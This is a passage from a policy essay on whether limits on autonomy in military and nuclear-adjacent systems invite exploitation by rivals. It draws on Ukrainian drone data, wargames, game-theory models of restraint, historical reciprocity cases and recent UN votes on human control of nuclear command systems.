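Limiting autonomy can make a military system safer and still be a mistake if it leaves a country open to attack. Critics of unilateral restraint expect a rival with faster machines to see a chance to win, and the slower country to compensate, perhaps by preparing to launch its missiles at the first warning. Either reaction could cancel the safety gained from fewer errors.

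The critics are right about a few defensive tasks that people are too slow to perform. Their argument is weaker for nuclear retaliation, because a country whose forces will survive an attack doesn't have to respond within minutes. The question is harder when a country doubts its forces would survive, but even then automation is usually a poor remedy.

### Tasks where seconds matter

The need for machine speed is clearest when a warship defends itself against a low-flying missile, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one flying at three times the speed of sound takes less than 30.

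Guns that defend against drones have even less time. The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes AI-driven turrets near Kyiv that fire at jet-powered attack drones on their final approach. At 500 kilometres an hour, such a drone crosses its last 1.5 kilometres in about 11 seconds.

Cyber defence can be just as urgent. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. Software that disconnects an infected machine from its network has to act before an administrator has read the alert. A counterattack has no such deadline and might damage a network that carries nuclear orders, so a state can automate the defence and still require human approval before striking back.

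| Task | Time available | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile that skims the sea | About 0.5 to 1.5 minutes | Decide beforehand when and where the gun may fire by itself |
| Shoot down a jet drone with a gun | About 0.2 minutes | The same |
| Isolate an infected computer | Seconds to minutes | Review the action afterwards |
| Launch on warning of missiles from Russia to the United States | 30 minutes of flight, under 10 for the president | Compare satellite and radar data, then choose |
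| Launch on warning of missiles from a submarine near the coast | About 15 minutes of flight, and only a few for the president | Little more than check the data |
| Retaliate with forces that have survived | Hours or days | Investigate, consult and choose |
| Follow a missile submarine, or plan a strike on a satellite | Usually hours to weeks | Ask for fresh evidence and approval |

Most tasks that need machine speed take place close to what they protect, and a government can limit where and when automated systems perform them without slowing the systems down. The shooting down of the Tornado in 2003 shows that these systems still need careful limits on what counts as a target.

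Retaliation is different because a president has under ten minutes to decide only if he wants to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, and submarines at sea could fire the next day.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have much less time. Over short distances, a missile on its most efficient path flies for about

t = √(2s/g)

where *s* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 kilometres apart, which gives just over six minutes. From Lahore to New Delhi, about 430 kilometres, it gives five. The time the rocket spends under power adds perhaps another minute. After a radar had detected the missile and officers had checked the data, leaders might have two or three minutes left.

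That is too short for any sensible human decision, but it doesn't justify giving the decision to a machine, which would have no more evidence than the leaders. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew for about seven minutes and crashed in Pakistan. Pakistan did not fire back. A perfect sensor would have reported a real Indian missile on its way, and only the passage of time could show that India had not meant to attack. This suggests that neither country can safely launch on warning, however good its software.

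India is better placed to wait than Pakistan because it has missile submarines and far more territory in which to hide its launchers. Pakistan is smaller, has weaker conventional forces and relies more on nuclear weapons to make up for them. Horowitz thinks that North Korea, "or even Pakistan", might be more tempted by automation than states with secure arsenals.

### What a limit could cost in Ukraine

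Armies have suffered by adopting technology too late. Horowitz cites the Union generals of the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready. Their army probably fought worse as a result.

The best current figures on how automation affects drone success rates come from Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Operators said that small drones steered by live video succeed on only about 10–15% of missions, and that even very skilled pilots reach only 30–50%. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds. When software steers the final approach, the success rate rises to about 70–80%, and a unit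 can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

Some of these figures may come from companies that sell the software, and nobody compared the same pilots on the same targets with and without it. A trial in September 2026 provides a partial check. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that seven manufacturers' drones each had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven hit it at least twice in three attempts. A drone that hits 75% of the time would do this 84% of the time, so the result is roughly consistent with CSIS's figures. But a drone that hits 60% of the time would do it 65% of the time, and seven manufacturers are too few to show which hit rate is closer to the truth.

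The ministry adds that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold in 2026. This is a total, not a success rate, so Ukraine may have flown more of these drones as well as better ones.

The software was less dependable not long ago. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Both armies struggled with such drones in 2024 and early 2025, and focused on drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. So even on this battlefield, autonomy was not the only way to counter jamming, because a pilot could control a fibre-optic drone throughout its flight.

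In most of the Ukrainian cases, a person also chose the target. The operator confirms it, and the software then flies the last stretch. This bounded autonomy accounts for all of the measured gain. The figures suggest that banning automatic guidance would put Ukraine at a serious disadvantage. They don't measure the effect of requiring a human to choose the target, because Ukraine already does that.

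These hit rates are also a poor guide to nuclear-adjacent tasks. Drone units make thousands of attempts and usually find out at once whether each one worked, so engineers can retrain the software on its failures. No one can practise on real nuclear attacks. Errors could also be more serious, since software that mistakes a nuclear launcher for an ordinary truck could lead to an attack on a nuclear force, whereas a drone that misses a truck wastes only a cheap machine. Even in Ukraine, a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians, an expert told UNN (*Without GPS and constant communication*).

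### How automation could threaten the forces that retaliate

A success rate of 80% is excellent against trucks but far too low to disarm a nuclear power. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and its enemy has an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, it will destroy all 50 only about 8% of the time. On average, two or three launchers will survive.

Horowitz points out that an attacker who finds truck-mounted launchers still has to track them all at the same time, pass their positions to the forces that will strike, and hit them before they move. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres during a missile's 15-minute flight. Satellites and drones that watched continuously, with software to merge their data, would make the launchers easier to track and hit, though decoys, tunnels and bad weather would offset some of that gain.

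Submarines are even harder to track. A submarine that travels at 5 knots for a day after the hunter loses contact could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, larger than Greece. Tracking would be easiest in narrow waters that submarines have to cross, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and British and Chinese submarines both face such passages. But underwater drones have little power, and seawater makes it hard for them to send back what they find. Horowitz judges that fielding enough sensors would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

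A recent game about a conventional war over Taiwan had similar results (Garlauskas 2026, *Aquatic Tiger*). Long-range underwater drones did well at surveillance before the war and at attacks in narrow passages, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. Garlauskas expects them to be useful but not decisive.

An attack on NC3 is the most worrying route because it could disable many launchers at once. The 8% figure was calculated by assuming that each launcher survives or fails independently, which would be wrong if a cyberattack blocked launch orders. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, most nuclear powers have some ability to try this, but secretly gaining control of an NC3 network remotely is extremely difficult.

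Fear of these methods can do damage before any of them works. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a group of experts thought AI-aided intelligence could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. In its paper for RAND, the group adds that a capability may affect deterrence even if it exists only in a rival's imagination. A state's boasts about submarine-hunting drones can therefore frighten a rival even if the drones do not work.

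### Automate the response or protect the forces

A frightened state can try to make sure that it will retaliate in time. The best-known proposal of this kind is for an American dead hand. The state can instead harden, hide and disperse its forces and the network that directs them, so that it doesn't have to retaliate quickly.

Automatic launch systems and sturdier command networks both work by discouraging deliberate attack, so neither can reduce the total risk by more than the risk of such an attack. Suppose that risk is 1 in 2,000 a year. An automatic launch system that adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of mistaken launch would then make the country less safe, even if it deterred every attack. Buried cables and spare command posts may deter less well, but they don't add a risk that a misread sensor will start a war.

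The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, recommends that if the United States can't afford the highest standard of protection throughout NC3, it should concentrate on a "thin line" of the most vital parts and employ teams to test them by attacking as an enemy would.

But new submarines take many years to build, whereas a government might install launch software in months, and the states with the most to fear are often the least able to afford submarines. Dispersal can also be dangerous, because launchers that leave their bases only in a crisis may look as if they are about to fire. Moving them regularly in peacetime is safer.

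Some automated systems would make nuclear forces harder to find. Horowitz notes that nuclear-armed drones that stayed at sea for months might make a small arsenal more likely to survive. But they would have no crew on board to notice that something had gone wrong, and a state that needs to hide its forces better can usually find safer ways to do it.

It is harder to say whether a slower conventional force makes nuclear war more likely. Nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, and Horowitz argues that even a quick defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence. This argument is weaker where the same networks direct both conventional and nuclear forces.

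### What people do in wargames

The objection to restraint is a prediction about how frightened or confident leaders would behave, and researchers have tested parts of it on people. The most useful study is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which put 580 players in 115 teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more severe crisis, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

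The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Some learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. For the rest, either both sides had the weapon or neither did.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used the cyber weapon in the severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
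|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None given | 0% |

No team that had a weakness in its command network but no cyber weapon used a nuclear weapon, and in the milder crisis 60% of the players on those teams said the weakness had made them more restrained. These results contradict the common expectation that a state will strike first if it fears for its command network. The danger came from the confident teams. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces in the severe crisis, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack. Over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

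But many teams with the weakness did turn to riskier arrangements, such as giving launch authority to lower commanders or letting machines launch. One team that had both the weapon and the weakness ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. Under it, a successful hack would have started a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams made such choices, so the game shows that people do this under pressure but not how often.

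This is the best experimental support for the objection. A vulnerable side may well embolden its rival and delegate its own launch decisions. But the teams were vulnerable because an enemy could hack their network, and adding more software to it would not obviously help. Schneider and colleagues expect NC3 to become a more tempting target for rivals as it grows more digital, centralised and automated. They recommend spreading the network over more nodes and pathways so that an attacker can't be sure of success, since uncertainty made people cautious in their game.

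Only nine of the 97 teams that played the severe crisis used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21% and 11% depends on a few teams. The teams also had no live opponent, and the researchers made the cyber weapon stronger than any that is likely to exist to test the worst case.

RAND's game on AI and deterrence gives both sides fast autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong describes its setting as a future in which China dominates its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. In the game, the fighting killed people, and Wong recalls that from then on "it was a different game".

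*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the 2020 study based on the game, says in its summary that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their machines' level of autonomy to signal resolve. A rival may therefore read any change during a crisis as a threat, which is a reason for a state to announce its limits beforehand. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, so a more automated force may not always be more intimidating. But the game was exploratory, and every side had autonomous systems, so it can't show what happens to a side without them.

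Other games showed smaller or opposite effects. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial in early 2023, varying how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The rival's level of adoption had no observable effect on the players' strategies. If real leaders behave the same way, falling somewhat behind in AI may not invite much extra aggression, though a strategy chosen in a simulation is weak evidence about a decision to go to war.

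In a wargame experiment described in War on the Rocks, players escalated less when a drone was shot down than when a crewed aircraft was. A limit on autonomy would therefore be counterproductive if it put crews back into dangerous places, but it need not, because a person can fly a drone from the ground.

### When two fast systems meet

Stock markets provide a well-documented example of how automated systems can escalate together. On 6 May 2010, when traders were already nervous, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to the inquiry by the two federal market regulators. The investor's program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Within minutes, American share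 indices fell by another 5–6%.

At 2:45:28 p.m. a circuit breaker on the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Each program had followed its rules, and the crash came from how those rules interacted.

The same thing can happen between armed forces. Suppose one side answers every hostile act with one *p* times as severe, and the other side answers with one *q* times as severe. Each full exchange then multiplies the severity by *pq*. If both factors are 1.5, each exchange makes the conflict 2.25 times as severe. If an exchange takes ten seconds, the conflict becomes nearly 58 times as severe after five exchanges, in less than a minute.

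If one side caps its own factor at 0.6, *pq* falls to 0.9 and the conflict slowly dies down, even though the rival's machines are as aggressive as before. A more aggressive rival would require a stricter cap, such as one below one-third against a factor of 3. Requiring an officer's approval also slows the exchange. If the officer takes ten minutes, the rival's machines have to wait ten minutes for something to react to, and leaders have time to telephone each other.

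This argument for capping autonomy assumes that the rival's machines react only to what the other side does. If they instead advance whenever nobody resists, the cap will let them. A state therefore has to exempt the defences that protect its own forces and apply the cap to steps that would widen the fighting, such as jamming a satellite or attacking a command post.

The 2010 flash crash supports that distinction. The exchange's pause worked partly because it stopped everyone at once, and no authority can do that to two navies. Many trading firms also paused on their own that afternoon, which left too few buyers and made individual shares fall further. A navy that switched off its missile defences to calm a crisis might also make it worse. No one could undo the sinking of a ship the way exchanges later cancelled thousands of absurd trades.

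Experts who played a game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution reached a similar view about encounters between American and Chinese drones. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels even if China refuses to, or agrees and then cheats (Breaking Defense, 2024). They expected the rules to reduce accidents and escalation driven by algorithms. This is a judgement, and nobody has measured the effect, but a navy gives up little by following rules for avoiding collisions, and the rules don't slow its missile defences.

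## Whether rivals copy restraint or exploit it

Many limits on autonomy would burden a navy more than collision rules do, so it matters whether its rival will copy them, ignore them or take advantage. But in a simple game-theory model, if the automation is dangerous enough, a state should hold back whatever its rival does.

The historical record is mixed. Moscow matched one American step within eight days, but answered another by secretly expanding its stock of the weapons the United States had given up. In both cases, Moscow's view of the weapons' usefulness explains its response better than whether anyone could check what it did.

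### A game with two players

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to let some nuclear-adjacent system act on its own. A state that automates alone gains an advantage worth *g*. A state that is the only one not to automate loses *l*. Automating also carries an accident cost, *k*, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. If both automate, their advantages cancel out and each is left with the accident cost. One state's payoffs are then:

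| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0 | −*l* |
| **State automates** | *g* − *k* | −*k* |

If the rival restrains, the state does better to restrain when *k* is greater than *g*. If the rival automates, the state does better to restrain when *k* is greater than *l*. That leaves four possibilities:

| Accident cost | Best choice for each state | Result |
|---|---|---|
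| *k* above both *g* and *l* | Restrain, whatever the rival does | Both restrain |
| *k* below both *g* and *l* | Automate, whatever the rival does | A prisoner's dilemma: each gets −*k*, though both would prefer 0 |
| *k* above *g* but below *l* | Do the same as the rival | It depends on trust |
| *k* above *l* but below *g* | Do the opposite of the rival | A game of chicken: one automates and the other puts up with it |

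The same two countries can be in different rows for different systems. A state with a secure second-strike capability gains little from automatic launch and loses little without it, while an accident could kill millions, so it can refuse to automate launch whatever its rivals do. For a ship's defence against sea-skimming missiles, *l* is the loss of the ship, and both navies automate. Submarine-hunting drones are harder to assign to a row because people disagree about all three numbers.

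When the outcome depends on trust, a state should restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will also restrain is greater than

(*l* − *k*) / (*l* − *g*)

If *g* is 1, *k* is 2 and *l* is 4, the state needs to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival. If *k* rises to 3, one-third is enough.

In the game, an accident harms only the state that automated, but a nuclear war would harm both. Counting the harm from the rival's accidents makes mutual automation worse but doesn't change the state's best choice, because the state suffers that harm whether or not it automates. This is also why *b* made no difference in the four-part sum. Accidents that happen only when both sides automate do affect the choice, because they give a state a reason to hold back when its rival automates. If they add a harm *i*, a state with an automated rival should choose restraint whenever *k* + *i* is greater than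 *l*.

Governments act on their estimates of *k*. A general who thinks the software almost never fails may see a prisoner's dilemma, while engineers who expect more failures see an obvious case for restraint. A state therefore has a selfish reason to tell its rival about accidents, since a rival that learns how often such systems fail may restrain itself without an agreement.

### Safer machines and greater risks

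Making the machines safer can leave both sides worse off. Suppose *g* and *l* are both 3 and *k* is 5, so both sides choose restraint and each gets 0. If better software then lowers *k* to 2, automating becomes the better choice for each side, so both automate and each gets −2. If *k* later falls to 0.5, each loses only 0.5. The danger is greatest when the software has just become good enough that both sides choose to automate.

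*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models technology races between states and describes a similar effect. Under some conditions in the model, making a technology less dangerous raises the total risk because competitors take more chances with it.

In 2016, Armstrong and colleagues published an influential race model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates for companies. Each competitor chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The highest score wins, and cutting safety raises a competitor's score, so one competitor's cuts encourage the others to cut too.

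When everyone knows how capable the others are, the leader's head start and the enmity between competitors determine how much safety the leader can keep without being overtaken. Let *s* be the leader's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Let *D* be its head start, measured so that a competitor going from full safety to none gains 1. Let *e* be enmity, which is 0 if a competitor doesn't mind losing and 1 if a rival's victory seems as bad as a disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to *s* − *D*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), so it will accept defeat as long as *s* is no more than *D*/*e*. Between bitter enemies, with *e* at 1, a leader with a head start of 0.5 can keep 50% safety, but one with a head start of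 0.1 can keep only 10%.

In this model, a state that gives up part of its lead may make the race closer and more dangerous. But the model assumes that the race ends with a single winner. Navies buy submarine-hunting drones year after year without either side winning outright, so they are probably under less pressure to cut safety.

Researchers have also watched people play a race game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). In each round, a company picks Safe, which moves it forward by 1 and costs money, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and adds to its risk of a setback. Players don't know how many rounds the race will last. The company in the lead at the end takes the prize, and only the winner can suffer the setback.

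*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found no significant difference in unsafe choices between a maximum setback risk of 60% and one of 90%. Players didn't take noticeably more chances when the race was safer, which is some evidence against the temptation effect. But both risks are so high that the result provides little evidence about the effect of a fall from 60% to 5%.

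The players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Their choices depended on whether the opponent had acted unsafely and on who was ahead. That behaviour looks more like the game of trust than the prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests that a first unsafe move does lasting damage, though it doesn't prove that starting safely has a lasting benefit. A government also can't work out a rival's response by asking a language model to play the rival, because models that played the same game chose more extreme and less varied strategies than people did.

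*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models competitors that can reward each other for safe conduct or punish each other for unsafe conduct. Punishment improves behaviour under a wider range of conditions but holds back useful innovation when the technology turns out to be fairly harmless. Rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous the technology is.

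### Osgood's announced steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood designed a scheme of this kind for the superpowers in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

A government that follows GRIT announces a series of steps to reduce tension. It describes each step in advance and says when it will happen. It invites the rival to reciprocate, but doesn't make the step conditional on that. Then it does exactly what it promised, and keeps going for a while even if the rival does nothing, because a suspicious rival will probably think the first step is a trick.

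The steps should be easy to see and cover different subjects. None may threaten the state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons or resist a conventional attack. If the rival responds in kind, the next steps can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the state resists firmly on that point, but only enough to restore the earlier position.

Bayes' rule shows why the steps have to involve some sacrifice. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the state sincerely means to restrain itself. A sincere state would have a 90% chance of keeping its drones in port for six months, and an insincere one a 30% chance. After seeing the drones stay in port, the rival should raise its estimate to 75%, which is above the two-thirds it needed in the example. A speech that a sincere state would give 90% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time would raise the estimate only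 to 53%.

The usual example of GRIT is President Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. But the three countries were already negotiating over nuclear tests before the speech, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both superpowers eight months earlier, so it is hard to know how much the speech contributed.

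GRIT suits a rival that would restrain itself if it trusted the other side. It won't work on a rival whose *g* is greater than its *k*, because that rival does better to automate even when it is certain that the other side won't. To hold back, such a rival needs a reason to fear the consequences of automating.

### What rivals did after earlier steps

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons based with NATO allies in Europe. Some American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech that December, and Americans also raised it with Soviet contacts.

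Soviet forces later adopted similar controls. The American hints may have helped, but Soviet leaders distrusted their own officers enough to want locks anyway. Locks fall in the first row of the game because they greatly reduce the danger of unauthorised use and barely weaken the military. Some American commanders did worry that locks would lose them time in a war. A state gains from its own locks even if its rival has none, and gains more if the rival copies them.

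In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other country. American forces destroyed their stocks, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. It did so partly because Soviet officials doubted that the Americans had stopped, and the convention had no inspectors to confirm it.

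This is the clearest case of a rival exploiting restraint, but it is much harder to show that stopping left the United States worse off. American officials had concluded that germ weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, so *l* was small. The Soviet Union also suffered an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. But Soviet scientists also developed germs that resisted standard medicines, and the United States was fortunate that nobody used them in a war.

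On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range land-based nuclear weapons from around the world, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. President Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections. Bush's main worry was that the Soviet Union was falling apart and might lose control of its weapons. Gorbachev shared this worry, so the two leaders needed little trust to want the same thing. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and without inspections the two sides couldn't settle the dispute.

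A fourth case shows that Washington doesn't always copy Moscow. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to follow. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

| First step | What the rival did | Could the rival check the first step? |
|---|---|---|
| American locks, from 1962 | Adopted similar controls later | Hardly |
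| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Signed a ban, then secretly expanded its programme | No |
| American nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Announced similar steps after eight days | In part |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | Kept testing | Largely, with seismometers |

In the table, a rival's ability to verify a step doesn't predict whether it copied that step. The Soviet Union copied locks that it couldn't see, and the United States declined to copy a halt that its instruments could largely confirm. In each case, the rival did what it thought suited it. Four well-known cases can't show how often rivals copy restraint, but they give a government reason to ask, before it takes a step, whether its rival would want the same thing for itself.

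### Pledges of human control

Promises to keep nuclear use under human control have spread slowly among nuclear powers. In May 2024, two years after the American, British and French pledges, Paul Dean of the State Department said that China and Russia would be welcome to make the same promise, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China did so in part that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

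India followed in October 2026, when Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told a United Nations committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

This looks like copying, but the later promises are narrower. The 2022 version covers the information that reaches a president, while the US–China and Indian versions cover only the decision itself. A country could therefore keep the narrower promise while relying on software alone to determine whether an attack was under way. The promise also required states to give up only something they never wanted, so it shows little about how they would treat a limit on their drones.

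The most recent understanding is broader and vaguer. On 20 November 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" and said AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

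Neither government has published terms. If Bessent's account is right, this is the first time the two countries have extended the idea to conventional operations, where most nuclear-adjacent systems are used. But a person who switches on a swarm of drones and then leaves has been "involved" in the operation, and jamming one satellite may not count as a "major" operation, even if the satellite carries nuclear orders. Bessent added that the understanding would not affect the countries' competition for supremacy in AI.

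A pledge can still be useful without inspectors if its text is clear enough for people to recognise a breach. Officials can cite it when a colleague proposes to break it, and it makes an open reversal more embarrassing.

### Votes at the United Nations

In the autumn of 2025, Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution, which isn't legally binding, demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that say so, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from Singapore's RSIS.

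The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

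The American, British and French governments objected that the text left out the ways AI could improve NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia instead wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject among themselves first, as part of strategic stability as a whole. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate added that countries had not yet agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so they could interpret any commitment differently.

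The most important objection for nuclear-adjacent systems came from Pakistan, which said the resolution left out dangers beyond nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution does not cover, for example, a drone that follows missile submarines.

Some friendlier countries also made these complaints. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, but thought one passage confused the weaknesses of digital systems in general with those of AI. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition without winning over the nuclear powers, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

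The United States, Britain, France and China had all promised some form of human control before they declined to support a resolution that demanded it. They objected to the wording and to a process in which countries without nuclear weapons set the terms. Their votes are better evidence that a treaty on NC3 is a long way off than that the nuclear powers want to automate.

American policy has also hardened. The United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but against its successor in 2025, warning that the text could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution passed by 167 to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also opposed, according to a United Nations record.

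UN members held a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. By October the United States was telling the disarmament committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of weapons, but all nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The main military powers did attend talks on autonomous weapons in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the regulation that around 100 countries wanted, according to Africanews'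 *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

### Limits a rival can see

As Lin noted, nobody can check a limit on software without seeing the code. Even if a state let inspectors read the code, which no nuclear power is likely to do, it could install a different version after they left.

How much this matters depends on the game. A state whose *k* is above both *g* and *l* doesn't need verification, because it would restrain itself anyway. Verification matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side has a reason to cheat. If the two states make the same choice every year, and each will automate for good once it discovers that the other has cheated, they may both hold back. Let *δ* be how much a state values next year compared with this one, and let *n* be the number of years that cheating stays hidden. Both sides will keep to restraint if

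*δ*ⁿ ≥ 1 − *k*/*g*

If *k* is 1, *g* is 3, *l* is 2 and *δ* is 0.9, restraint survives if each side can detect cheating within three years, but not if detection takes four. A change in a drone's software could easily stay hidden longer than that.

States can get around part of the problem by agreeing on conduct that the other side will see. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a good model. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The two navies met every year to review complaints. Neither government had to reveal or give up any equipment, and the crews could see any breach.

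A similar agreement could require uncrewed vessels to keep a set distance from foreign warships and display identifying signals. It would apply to the encounter in the strait, where two sets of drones jammed each other, and would work whatever software either side used.

Notifications also need little verification. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or about unidentified objects on their warning systems. Governments could add the loss of control over an autonomous system to that list. A state that has lost a drone near a rival's submarine base has good reason to report it truthfully, since the rival may otherwise mistake the drone for an attack.

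Advance notice of a launch can fail, though. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message hadn't reached the radar crew. Under a 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles such as the one India fired by accident in 2022. Advance notice couldn't have prevented that accident anyway, and an immediate telephone call would have helped more.

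These measures mainly reduce the risk that automated systems start a catastrophe by interacting (*c*) and the risk that one side misreads the other. They barely reduce *b*, because a rival that behaves perfectly at sea can still run untested software in its warning centre.

A rival can learn more from design choices if they limit what a machine is physically able to do. A government can leave weapons off a reconnaissance drone, or build separate satellites for nuclear and conventional messages. A promise to keep underwater drones away from a rival's missile submarines is less convincing, because the rival can't distinguish a drone that stayed away from one it failed to detect. A small battery is better evidence, because a drone that can run for only two days at 3 knots will travel at most about 270 kilometres, whatever its software. A ship could carry it closer, but the rival would be much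 more likely to see the ship.

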